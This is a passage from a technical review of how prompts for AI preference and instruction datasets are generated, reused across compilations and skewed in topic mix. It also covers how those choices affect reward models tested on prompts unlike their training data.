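Evol-Instruct and UltraChat helped equally with coding, but only UltraChat improved reasoning. The paper concludes that the choice of prompts matters, while the strength of the models that wrote the responses makes relatively little difference. The averages support this less clearly than the individual tests do, because the two sources differ by 0.5 points on average, while sets of 10,000 with responses from weak, middling and strong models differ by up to 0.8.

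Persona Hub, a collection of descriptions of imaginary people, chains from one supposed prompt author to another. Some personas are generated from their relationships to earlier ones, so a nurse might lead to a patient or a colleague. This resembles a referral survey more than Self-Instruct does, but degree weights are unavailable because an imaginary person can't report how many others could have led to them. The relationships also reflect what is likely under the model, which may differ from how real people are connected.

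### Fifteen rounds of terminal tasks

None of these projects shows how the mix of topics changes over a long chain. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a dataset called Recursive Synthetic Terminal Tasks. In each task, a model does a job by typing commands into a computer, and a program checks whether it succeeded. These are therefore reinforcement-learning tasks, without pairs of responses or preference labels, but the way new tasks are generated from earlier ones is still relevant to prompts for preference data.

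The chain began with 639 tasks sampled from a dataset based on records of real terminal sessions. In each round, a language model took an existing task and extended its reference solution, then rewrote the checking program and the instructions to match. If the new solution passed the new check in a fresh environment and the instructions were consistent with it, the task joined the dataset and could be extended in the next round. Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks.

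In one chain of tasks, the original task was to compare some fixed pairs of data files, which took a ten-line solution. By the fifteenth round, the model also had to repair a faulty configuration and the data files, regenerate every comparison, and write reports on what had gone wrong. The solution had grown to 347 lines.

Li and colleagues limited what could go into each list of 1,000 parents so that a few families wouldn't dominate it. At most four parents could descend from the same original task, 160 could belong to one category, 280 could come from the same batch of earlier tasks, and 320 could come from one family of rewrites, such as those that add a build step. If the program couldn't find 1,000 parents within these limits, it relaxed them on a fixed schedule and recorded the limits it used.

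The limit on descendants resembles the coupon limit in respondent-driven sampling but is stricter, because it caps a seed's whole lineage. Coupons limit only direct recruits, so one seed can still have hundreds of descendants after several waves. Under the lineage cap, no original task accounted for more than 0.77% of any round.

Capping the number of descendants per seed can't bring back lineages that have died out. Li and colleagues traced the tasks in the first round to 363 original seeds, of which 218 still had descendants in the fifteenth round. If each seed is capped at four descendants, 218 lineages can fill only 872 places in a list of 1,000, so a chain that has lost this many seeds has to relax the cap to fill the list.

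### What a stable entropy conceals

Li and colleagues sorted the seeds into 19 domains and tracked the mix with normalized entropy. If p is a domain's share of the tasks, this is

−Σ p ln p / ln 19,

which equals 1 when all 19 domains are the same size and 0 when one domain holds everything. It went from 0.821 for the seeds to 0.817 in the fifteenth round. They concluded that there was no broad collapse of domains, and the figures support this.

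The domains' shares changed more than the entropy did. The entropy figures don't show that each domain kept its share, because entropy stays the same when domains swap shares. For example, a dataset with 70% cooking questions and 30% legal ones has the same entropy as one with those percentages reversed.

| Domain of the original task | Seeds | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
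| Build and compile | 23.3% | 22.6% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Scripting and automation | 16.1% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 20.7% |
| System administration | 13.6% | 14.3% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Version control and release | 5.3% | 6.2% | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| Network, web and API | 3.1% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Machine learning | 0.3% | 0.2% | none | none |
| Virtualization | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | none |

About 15% of the tasks in the last round would have to change domain to restore the seeds' proportions across all 19 domains, which is a fairly small change for 15 rounds of rewriting. Three domains disappeared, but they all started with very few seeds. Machine learning had two and virtualization had one, so chance alone could have eliminated them.

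Some of the changes may reflect the selection rules. The program favored parents that needed few resources to run, and the rewriting prompt discouraged tasks that need a network connection, which could explain the decline in network tasks. The limit of 160 per category may have reduced the number of build tasks, although that domain combines three of the original categories. If build tasks are 23% of what people do in a terminal, the limit made the dataset less representative.

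Each task in these figures also inherits its domain from its original seed, so a task descended from a version-control seed counts as version control whatever the rewrites have added. The shares therefore measure which families of tasks survived. Their rough stability means the process mostly preserved the seeds' proportions, but it isn't evidence that those proportions were right. If the researchers had started with twice as many security tasks, the same process would presumably have preserved that mix about as well.

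The domains stayed fairly stable, but other features of the tasks changed a lot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that generated the tasks, solved 90% of a sample from the first round within four attempts, but only 2.5% of a sample from the last. The tasks also became more alike. The typical similarity between a task and its nearest neighbour in the same round, measured by shared text, rose from 0.22 to 0.46. Builders who track only the mix of topics would miss both changes.

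The harder tasks were useful for training. Reinforcement learning on the whole collection raised the open model Qwen3.5-27B's score on a separate benchmark of terminal work from 41.2% to 49.4%. But a preference dataset meant to represent users needs to match the difficulty of their everyday requests, unlike a collection designed to teach difficult skills.

### Choosing seeds to widen coverage

Several projects have tried to improve generated prompts by choosing better seeds. *SEDI-INSTRUCT* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) starts with the 175 Self-Instruct tasks as seeds. Each seed's score is the share of instructions generated with its help that survive the similarity filter. If a seed has contributed to 25 instructions and 21 survived, its score is 0.84. As the run proceeds, the method replaces low-scoring seeds with generated instructions that appeared to have a strong effect on the model during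 training.

Filtering by score is meant to keep seeds that lead to varied prompts, but the scores also depend on the subject. Tasks to write a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) and to sort a list of numbers were among the lowest-scoring seeds, at about 0.62. Tasks to explain thunder and to write a recommendation letter were among the highest, at about 0.80. There may be fewer ways to word a request to sort a list. Removing low-scoring seeds would then shift the dataset away from technical tasks, even if users ask for them as often as other tasks.

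SeDi-Instruct loosens the similarity threshold for discarding instructions from 0.7 to 0.85, and compensates by spreading similar instructions across training batches. With the stricter threshold, Self-Instruct had to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000. SeDi-Instruct needed 36% fewer calls to the generating model for the same number of instructions.

The gain in quality was small. The same base model averaged 46.9 on four benchmarks after training on 30,164 instructions from SeDi-Instruct, and 46.1 after training on the same number from Self-Instruct. The reported 5.2% improvement is the mean of the relative gains on the four benchmarks. Most of it comes from AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's and the win rate rose from 4.6% to 5.4%. These results are for the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of replacing seeds.

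In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) chose seeds on a much larger scale for the Infinity Instruct Subject dataset. They pooled about seven million existing instructions and had a language model tag each one with the knowledge and skills it requires. They then selected about 1.2 million seeds, favouring instructions that had rare tags, had more than four tags, or were ones a base model did badly on. They rewrote these with Evol-Instruct and added prompts aimed at a trained model's weaknesses, which produced about 1.5 million new instructions.

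To make prompts on rare subjects more likely to be included, the researchers kept every instruction with a tag that occurred fewer than 200 times, and 30% of those with a tag that occurred 200 to 500 times. But they had already dropped tags that occurred fewer than 100 times, treating them as noise, so an instruction on an extremely rare subject could lose the tag that would have marked it as rare.

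To measure coverage, Du and colleagues placed 20,000 instructions from each of several datasets on a two-dimensional map of meaning, divided the map into a grid, and calculated the entropy of each dataset's distribution across the cells. The entropy was 5.02 for Infinity Instruct Subject, 4.98 for Magpie (another synthetic dataset), and 4.65 for a dataset of real conversations with chatbots.

The real conversations were thus less evenly spread than the synthetic prompts. Many people ask for similar things, so a representative sample should cluster around common requests. A higher entropy means that the dataset covers more kinds of prompt or is spread more evenly across them. If a builder wants to reproduce the mix of user requests, an entropy well above that of real conversations would be a warning sign.

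Broad coverage can still be a good goal for training. A version of Llama-3-8B trained on Infinity Instruct Subject won 36.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while Meta's own instruction-trained version won 22.9%. The two versions differ in their entire training processes, so this gap is weak evidence about the choice of seeds. In a more direct test with subsets of 20,000 instructions each, performance rose with the number of grid cells a subset occupied. At that size, coverage appeared to matter more than difficulty.

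### Why an invented prompt has no inclusion probability

Survey weighting requires that each member of the population exist whether or not anyone samples it, which isn't true of prompts that a language model generates. The argument below is an inference from survey theory, since the papers on generated prompts don't discuss inclusion probabilities.

A language model assigns a probability to every text it might write. A dataset builder with access to the model could therefore calculate the chance q that it produces a particular prompt from a given set of examples, then account for the random choice of examples and the filters. This may seem to supply the missing inclusion probability.

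The correct weight for a prompt is proportional to p/q, where p is its share of the target population and q is its probability of being sampled. In a survey of a population of N people, each person counts once, so p is 1/N for everyone and the weights depend only on q. For generated prompts, p also varies and is usually unknown. For example, a model might write "Explain tides to a six-year-old who loves boats", which perhaps no user has ever typed. Its p would then be zero, although it could be a good stand-in for many requests to explain science to children. Weighting by 1/q alone would treat every text the model can write as equally common among users, including texts that nobody would send.

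Theoretical work on training can leave aside the question of which prompts to use. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for example, assumes that prompts come from a given distribution and studies how a model gets better at answering them by judging its own answers. A guarantee about that improvement applies to whatever prompts the builder supplies, so it doesn't help the builder choose a distribution.

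A builder can get around the lack of exact matches by sorting the generated prompts and a sample of real ones into types, then using each type's share of the real prompts in place of p. This works only for features that the types distinguish. If they distinguish topic but not difficulty, a dataset like the terminal tasks could match the real topics perfectly and still consist almost entirely of problems that are far too hard. The method also requires real prompts, which Yuan and colleagues said would ideally have replaced their generated ones.

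## Datasets assembled from other popular datasets

Developers who want more prompts can combine datasets that others have published instead of searching for prompts or generating them. Their compilation may later become part of someone else's. Prompts then spread by chaining, where the items are whole datasets and each dataset is linked to the sources its makers used. Prompts from a popular source therefore have many ways into new compilations.

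Most research on these links concerns instruction datasets, which have one answer per prompt instead of two or more to compare. It is still relevant because builders of preference datasets take many of their prompts from instruction datasets.

### Tracing 83 datasets to their sources

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, mapped the links between datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They started from 83 popular datasets for general requests, mathematics, code and science, chosen for their downloads, likes and citations. For each one, a program built from several language models followed these steps:

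1. Check that the dataset is on Hugging Face and dates from 2020 or later.
2. Read its documentation, along with any papers, blog posts and code repositories that the documentation mentions.
3. List the datasets that its makers used as sources, leaving out those they mention only as tests or comparisons. Record the evidence for each source and how they used it.
4. Merge different names for the same source, discard any source newer than the dataset supposedly built from it, and put the rest in the queue for tracing.

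People checked the program's low-confidence links. Tracing stopped at root datasets, which had no identifiable sources or were too old. The program found 430 datasets and 971 links.

A few sources are reused often, especially in mathematics. hendrycks_math, a collection of competition problems, was a direct source for 19 other datasets, and GSM8K, a collection of word problems, was a direct source for 14. FLAN, the most reused general-purpose source, was a direct source for only seven.

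The number of new general-purpose root datasets fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the collection of broad, general text has levelled off. But the method may explain part of the drop, because a root enters the map only if it is one of the 83 seeds or an ancestor of one, and builders had had little time to reuse datasets from 2025. The early YouTube crawl missed the newest videos for the same reason.

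### How one prompt gets counted several times

Suppose dataset A has 1,000 mathematics prompts. Dataset B combines A with 1,000 new health prompts, and dataset C combines A with 1,000 new legal prompts. Merging A, B and C gives 5,000 records but only 3,000 different prompts.

| Subject | Different prompts | Copies of each | Records | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 60% |
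| Health | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Law | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 20% |

Training a model on all the records gives mathematics three times the weight of health, a ratio nobody chose. Removing duplicates brings each subject back to a third of the records. Duplicates in a compilation mostly show how often builders reused the same source. Removing them would be a mistake in a log of real chatbot requests, where repetition shows what people often ask.

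Li and colleagues counted a record as a duplicate only if its instruction, input and answer all exactly matched those of another record. By this measure, 17 of the 83 datasets had more than 1% duplicates. The highest rate was 46.48%, in open-instruct-v1, which the map shows drawing on the Self-Instruct data both directly and through the Alpaca dataset. These two routes may not fully explain the duplicates, because Alpaca's makers used the Self-Instruct seeds to generate new instructions, few of which should match the older records word for word. The cause is clearer for Fast-Math-R1-SFT, whose makers combined OpenR1-Math-220k with a second dataset that already drew on it. In that dataset, 5.30% of the records were duplicates.

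Exact matching of whole records understates how often prompts repeat. Dataset builders often keep the prompts from an existing dataset and have a stronger model write new answers. If someone merges the old and new versions, every prompt appears twice, but exact matching doesn't detect the repeats because the answers differ.

### Sampling only from the roots

To avoid this duplication, Li and colleagues built a collection from root datasets alone. They ranked the 212 roots in the map by how many other datasets used them and dropped those that no other dataset used. They also excluded niche subjects and material that wasn't in question-and-answer form, which left 31 datasets with about 8.7 million records. Removing non-English text, very long or short records, and exact and near duplicates left 570,000 instructions.

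A root that has been copied many times enters such a collection only once. Popularity still has some influence, because a root had to be reused to qualify. The label "root" means only that the program found no source for the dataset. One of the 31 roots, Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT, also appears in the paper's list of datasets with overlapping sources, with 19.89% duplicates.

Li and colleagues measured the diversity of their collection using the Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022). Their collection scored 452.44, compared with 437.76 for OpenHermes-2.5, a popular compilation of 615,000 records, and 375.78 for the 939,000-record instruction dataset for Tulu 3, a family of open language models.

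The lead over OpenHermes-2.5 is only 3%, and it's hard to say how much of it comes from using roots, because Li and colleagues don't report a comparison in which derived datasets went through the same filters. They also don't report training a model on the collection.

### Diversity and representativeness

To calculate the Vendi score of n items, one first compares every item with every other and puts the similarities in an n × n table, with ones on the diagonal. After division by n, the table's eigenvalues λ are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

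exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the diversity score ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to n, the number of items, when they are all completely dissimilar. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. A score of 452 means that a collection is as diverse as 452 completely dissimilar prompts, under the researchers' chosen measure of similarity.

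Like the entropy measures for generated prompts, the Vendi score is higher for a more even spread, regardless of what users ask for. Suppose 90% of users' requests are about programming and 10% are about health. For simplicity, treat requests on the same subject as identical and requests on different subjects as completely dissimilar. The eigenvalues are then the subjects' shares.

| Programming | Health | Vendi score |
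|---|---|---|
| 90% (same as users) | 10% | 1.38 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.38 |

The even split scores highest, although it has five times too many health questions, and the representative dataset scores the same as its reverse. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) presents not needing to know how common each kind of item is as an advantage of such scores. That makes them easy to apply, but judging whether a dataset is representative requires knowing how common each kind is in the target population.

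### What the map may miss

Li and colleagues built their map by chaining from popular seeds, so it has the same selection bias as the datasets it describes. Their program followed links only from a dataset to its sources, so it could not find a source that no popular dataset had used, or an obscure compilation of well-known sources. The finding that 17 of 83 datasets had more than 1% duplicates comes from popular datasets and may not hold for others.

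*OpenDataArena* (2025), an earlier map by an overlapping team, found 411 datasets starting from 70 seeds, and 331 starting from ten science seeds alone. Popular datasets evidently share so many ancestors that the choice of seeds among them makes little difference. But both teams chose their seeds partly by popularity, so the agreement between their maps is weak evidence about datasets outside this group.

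The map also depends on documentation, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it omits sources that builders don't report. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, avoided this problem by comparing the prompts themselves. They studied datasets for reinforcement learning, made up mostly of mathematics problems with checkable answers. A program went through the datasets in order of release, looking for earlier copies of each prompt. When it found no exact match, it searched for prompts with a similar meaning, and people checked the results. The researchers traced over 99.7% of 1.45 million records to 20 original sources. This method can detect undocumented copying, but only from datasets whose text the researchers have. They too began with commonly used datasets.

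### The make-up of preference datasets

UltraFeedback shows how a builder's choices determine the mix of prompts. Cui and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from Evol-Instruct, 10,000 from UltraChat, and 20,000, nearly a third of the total, from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The rest came from FLAN and two sets of questions about truthfulness, TruthfulQA and FalseQA. For most of FLAN, they took ten instructions per task, regardless of how often people request that task.

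The UltraFeedback team included TruthfulQA in full, although it is also a standard benchmark. Li and colleagues found 811 of its 817 questions in the dataset. TruthfulQA is therefore a poor test of how a model trained on UltraFeedback handles new questions.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five datasets for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The largest, TuluDPO, is the preference mixture for Tulu 3 and has 272,898 pairs from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback and WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. ORPO is a selection of 44,218 pairs from existing datasets. HelpSteer has 10,681 prompts, mostly from ShareGPT, which is also a source for UltraFeedback, another of the five. Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks.

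A language model sorted the prompts by task. The table gives the largest categories for the other four datasets.

| Task | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
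| Advice seeking | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives conflicting figures for TuluDPO, including 5.3% for mathematics. The ones here agree with its main discussion.)

The share of mathematics ranges from 3.3% to 28.9% across these datasets, so they can't all represent the same population of users. A reward model trained on ORPO would give mathematics about eight times as much weight as one trained on UltraFeedback.

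### Overlap between preference datasets

TuluDPO contains UltraFeedback prompts, so a developer who combines the two counts many prompts twice. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), TuluDPO also reuses prompts from the project's instruction dataset, and *Fixing It in Post* (2025) lists FLAN as one of that dataset's sources, so a FLAN prompt could enter TuluDPO through either UltraFeedback or the instruction data.

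Djuhera and colleagues removed such duplicates when they built UltraMix, a selection of about 190,000 pairs from all five datasets. They favoured clear prompts and pairs in which a reward model also scored the chosen answer higher. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but a Llama model trained on it averaged 56.0 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for one trained on TuluDPO.

UltraMix draws on five datasets, but 81% of its pairs come from TuluDPO and only 4.4% from UltraFeedback. The 4.4% probably understates UltraFeedback's contribution. An early version of UltraMix had 170,000 pairs, about 25,500 of them from UltraFeedback. The researchers built the final version by adding pairs, yet it has only about 8,400 from UltraFeedback. Most likely, when a prompt occurred in both datasets, they increasingly kept the TuluDPO copy.

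Djuhera and colleagues also used the existing datasets to judge UltraMix's coverage, looking for underrepresented tasks by comparing each task's share of the selection with its share of the five datasets combined. If the combined datasets have too much mathematics for ordinary users, this check won't reveal it. The reward model, which comes from *RLHF Workflow* (2024), had been trained on UltraFeedback and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, among others. Preferences recorded on popular Reddit posts therefore helped determine which pairs entered UltraMix, even though none of the five datasets is a Reddit collection.

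Overlap also makes results look more independent than they are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on popular preference datasets, and lists UltraFeedback and three versions of the Tulu 3 mixture separately. The models trained on these four datasets have average scores between 68.1 and 68.8. Because the datasets share prompts, this similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unrelated.

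*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a method for generating preference data and tests it on UltraFeedback prompts, then on three other collections to see whether it generalizes. One collection combines UltraFeedback with Skywork, another preference dataset, and one is the Tulu 3 mixture. The clearest test of generalization is therefore the third, which uses Skywork's 80,000 prompts alone.

Shared prompts can also end up in both training and test data. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) set aside 24,806 pairs from versions of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer for a final test, then removed 2,245 of them (9%) because their prompts also appeared in the data used for training or earlier checks. It matched only prompts that were identical after standardising the text, so reworded copies could have remained in the test.

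## Reward models tested on prompts unlike their training prompts

A reward model trained on too many popular questions won't necessarily be worse on ordinary ones. How much worse it is, if at all, depends on whether people want different things from answers to different prompts and whether the model can learn those differences from its training data.

### One rule for two kinds of prompt

Suppose that only length affects people's choices, and that one response in every pair is 100 words longer than the other. On 90% of the training prompts, people prefer the longer response 70% of the time. On the remaining 10%, they prefer the shorter one 70% of the time.

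A very simple reward model might have a single coefficient, w, which it adds to the score for every 100 words, whatever the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer response then wins with probability σ(w). In the training data, it wins

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

of the comparisons. The average loss is −0.66 ln σ(w) − 0.34 ln(1 − σ(w)), which is smallest when σ(w) = 0.66. Solving for w gives ln(0.66/0.34), which also happens to be 0.66.

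The coefficient changes with the mix of prompts, even though nobody's preferences do.

| Prompts on which people prefer longer responses | Comparisons the longer response wins | w |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 75% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 34% | −0.66 |

With the 90% mix, the model ranks the longer response first on every prompt. It agrees with people 70% of the time on the common prompts but only 30% of the time on the rare ones, where guessing would do better. A 75% mix would produce the same rankings, because w would still be positive. If responses also differed in quality, the 75% mix would help, because a better answer would need a lead of only 0.41 points, instead of 0.66 with the 90% mix, to outrank a worse one that is 100 words longer.

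Now suppose the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt and has a separate coefficient for each. The loss splits into two parts, and the best coefficients are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for the common prompts and −0.85 for the rare ones, whatever their shares. Skew then affects only precision. The standard error of a coefficient estimated from n records is about 1/√(0.21n), where 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3. With 10,000 records, it is 0.02 for the common prompts and 0.07 for the rare ones, and both are small enough. With 100 records, only ten concern the rare prompts. The longer response will win at least six of those ten about 5% of the time, and the model will then learn the wrong sign for the rare prompts.

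If the dataset contains no prompts of the rare kind, the data do not determine the coefficient for that kind, however many other records there are. The model's behaviour on those prompts then depends on how it extrapolates.

Real reward models fall somewhere between these cases. They start as language models, which can distinguish a legal question from a recipe, so they can learn separate rules. But a single rule that works on nine tenths of the records already removes much of the loss, and there may be too few exceptions for the model to learn a separate rule for them.

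### Preferences that depend on the prompt

People's preferences vary with the subject. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. In conversations about computer science and AI, users tended to favour short responses and concise code. In those about the arts and humanities, they cared more about creativity and humour, and less than average about conciseness. *DecipherPref* (2023) found that people favoured longer summaries of news articles, but this preference was less obvious for summaries of Reddit posts.

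*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to such differences. Language models wrote four responses to the same request in different styles, then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, and the reward model has to pick the right response for each prompt.

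A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time. It would choose the right one for exactly a quarter of the prompts and get half of the pairwise comparisons right. The best reward model that Zhou and Li tested chose correctly 49% of the time and got 70% of the pairs right. It clearly took the prompt into account, but often not enough. Its ranking also depended on wording, and stayed the same across three phrasings of the same request in only 58% of cases.

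These results show that one-size-fits-all scoring is a real problem, but they don't show that skewed training prompts cause it, because Zhou and Li tested finished models without varying the models' training data. Their prompts also make the desired style fairly explicit, whereas in the length example the model has to infer it from the subject.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared people's choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork dataset. In a sample of that dataset, when only one response in a pair contained jargon, it was chosen 54% of the time. Despite this slight imbalance, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the rewritten pairs that tested jargon.

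To test whether training data could correct this, the researchers added pairs in which the rejected response contained extra jargon. Disagreement on jargon fell by 17 percentage points. The same treatment reduced disagreement on vagueness by 23 points but increased it slightly for lists and flattery. The models' scoring therefore depends at least partly on which patterns the training pairs contain. This fits the shared-rule argument, though the researchers changed the responses and didn't compare common subjects with rare ones.

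### Training on one dataset and testing on another

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes two ways test data can differ from training data. In a prompt shift, the test prompts come from a different distribution. In a response shift, the prompts come from the same distribution but the responses don't, for example because another model wrote them. Tests on a different dataset usually involve both shifts, and often different judges.

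Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran tests of this kind with three helpfulness datasets: HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and Anthropic Helpful (part of HH-RLHF). They mainly studied how well a large model learns from a smaller model's labels, but they also trained comparison models, built from Llama-3.1-8B, on the datasets' own labels. The table gives the accuracy of these comparison models.

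| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Figures are best compared within a column, because some test sets are harder than others. On each test set, the model trained on the matching dataset did best. The largest drop was on Anthropic Helpful, where the model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 11.7 points below the matching model. Guessing gives 50%, so this drop is about half of the matching model's advantage over guessing. A developer who tested the HelpSteer3 model only on held-out HelpSteer3 records would see 79% accuracy and no sign of the drop. Testing only on held-out posts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset has the same limitation.

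Le and colleagues also used three datasets for harmlessness, and they repeated everything with a second model, Qwen3-8B. Training on a different dataset from the one tested lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points across all 24 combinations. From their accuracy figures, the average loss works out to 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the harmlessness datasets, Llama models trained on the other two scored 92.6% and 96.5%, while the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.3%. Perhaps people agree more about what makes a response harmful than about what makes it helpful. But a mismatch between datasets doesn't always lower accuracy, and the quality of the training data can matter more.

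These losses can't be attributed to prompts alone. Prompts average 565 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful. Preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens, so a model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful is trained mostly on long answers and tested on short ones. People compared the responses in Anthropic Helpful, several annotators graded each pair in HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback. The largest dataset is also more than six times the size of the smallest. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate these causes.

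A modest loss in pairwise accuracy can become larger when a developer uses the reward model to choose among several responses. Le and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, with reward models trained on a smaller model's labels. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked the best of four responses 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the model trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful. These gaps of eight to nine points were larger than the gaps in pairwise accuracy, which were six to seven points.

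### A mathematics forum that did as well as all of StackExchange

The strongest evidence that a narrow range of prompts can be harmless comes from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. The researchers collected 800,000 preference pairs each from Reddit, StackExchange and Quora. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with more net votes. They also trained a reward model on StackExchange's mathematics board alone. All the reward models started from the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

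| Training data | Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes | Tests with a correct answer | Average of five benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 71.7% |
| Its mathematics board | 62.9% | 62.0% | 71.6% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 62.8% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 62.3% |

Training only on mathematics barely reduced performance. Some of the benchmarks include mathematical problems, which might have helped, but the result was the same on the Chatbot Arena votes, which cover general conversation. Wang and colleagues conclude that general human preferences can transfer across subjects. In terms of the length example, people may want much the same things, such as correct and complete answers, from both kinds of prompt. If so, the same rule is right for both, whichever prompts the model learned it from.

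The average could still hide losses on particular subjects. If most Chatbot Arena users want correct and complete answers, a model that learned to prefer them from mathematics will do well overall, even if it is poor at judging jokes or poems. With an agreement rate of 63%, there may also be many preferences that neither model learned.

Reddit's low scores don't show the effect of chaining either, because the researchers collected their own Reddit pairs instead of using the Stanford dataset, and the websites differ in their answers and voters as well as their questions. The comparison suggests that for a builder choosing between forums, the quality of answers and votes can matter more than the breadth of subjects.

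Wang and colleagues went on to train models on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. As training progressed, performance improved steadily on tests of spotting flawed answers but showed no clear trend on tests of subjective preferences. They suspect that some of the subjective tests reward particular styles, such as longer responses, while their models became more neutral about style with more training. If voters on one site have different tastes from users of another, more votes from the first site won't show what users of the second want.

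### Preference data and the models trained on it

Developers care about reward models mostly because they can use them to train other models, so *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared preference datasets by their effect on a finished language model, Tulu 2 13B, which is now rather old. The datasets included SHP-2, the larger successor to the Stanford dataset. The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO).

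| Preference data | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 61.0 |

Half a million pairs from SHP-2 left the average almost unchanged, while an eighth as many from UltraFeedback raised it by more than four points. The choice of forums probably doesn't explain the decline in coding, since StackExchange, which has many programming questions, caused a slightly larger decline. The answers are a more likely cause than the subjects, because people wrote the answers on both sites and language models wrote those in UltraFeedback. As in most such comparisons, however, prompts, responses and judges all changed together, so their effects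 can't be separated.

Another experiment with StackExchange supports this explanation. It compared DPO and PPO on a subset of 60,908 pairs. In PPO, a separate reward model scores responses that the language model writes during training. The coding score was 42.4 with DPO and 46.4 with PPO. Both methods used the same preference data, so the lower score with DPO may come from training the model directly on forum answers that differ from its own.

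PPO also needs prompts for the language model to respond to, and these can differ from the reward model's training prompts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared a 13B reward model trained only on UltraFeedback with one trained on a mixture of six datasets. The mixture raised the score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. Yet the language model trained with the mixture reward model averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 of the one trained with the UltraFeedback reward model. One possible reason is that the PPO prompts all came from UltraFeedback, so the ability to judge responses to a wider range of prompts was of little use.

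*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to changing only the prompts. The researchers started with an 8B Llama model fine-tuned on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. This model wrote several responses to each of 120,000 further prompts from the same collection. A large reward model scored the responses, and the researchers paired the best one with another chosen at random. They built a second preference dataset with the same response model but prompts generated by a language model. They then trained the Llama model on each dataset and used the large reward model to compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's.

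| Training prompts | Win rate on real prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 |
| Generated | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |

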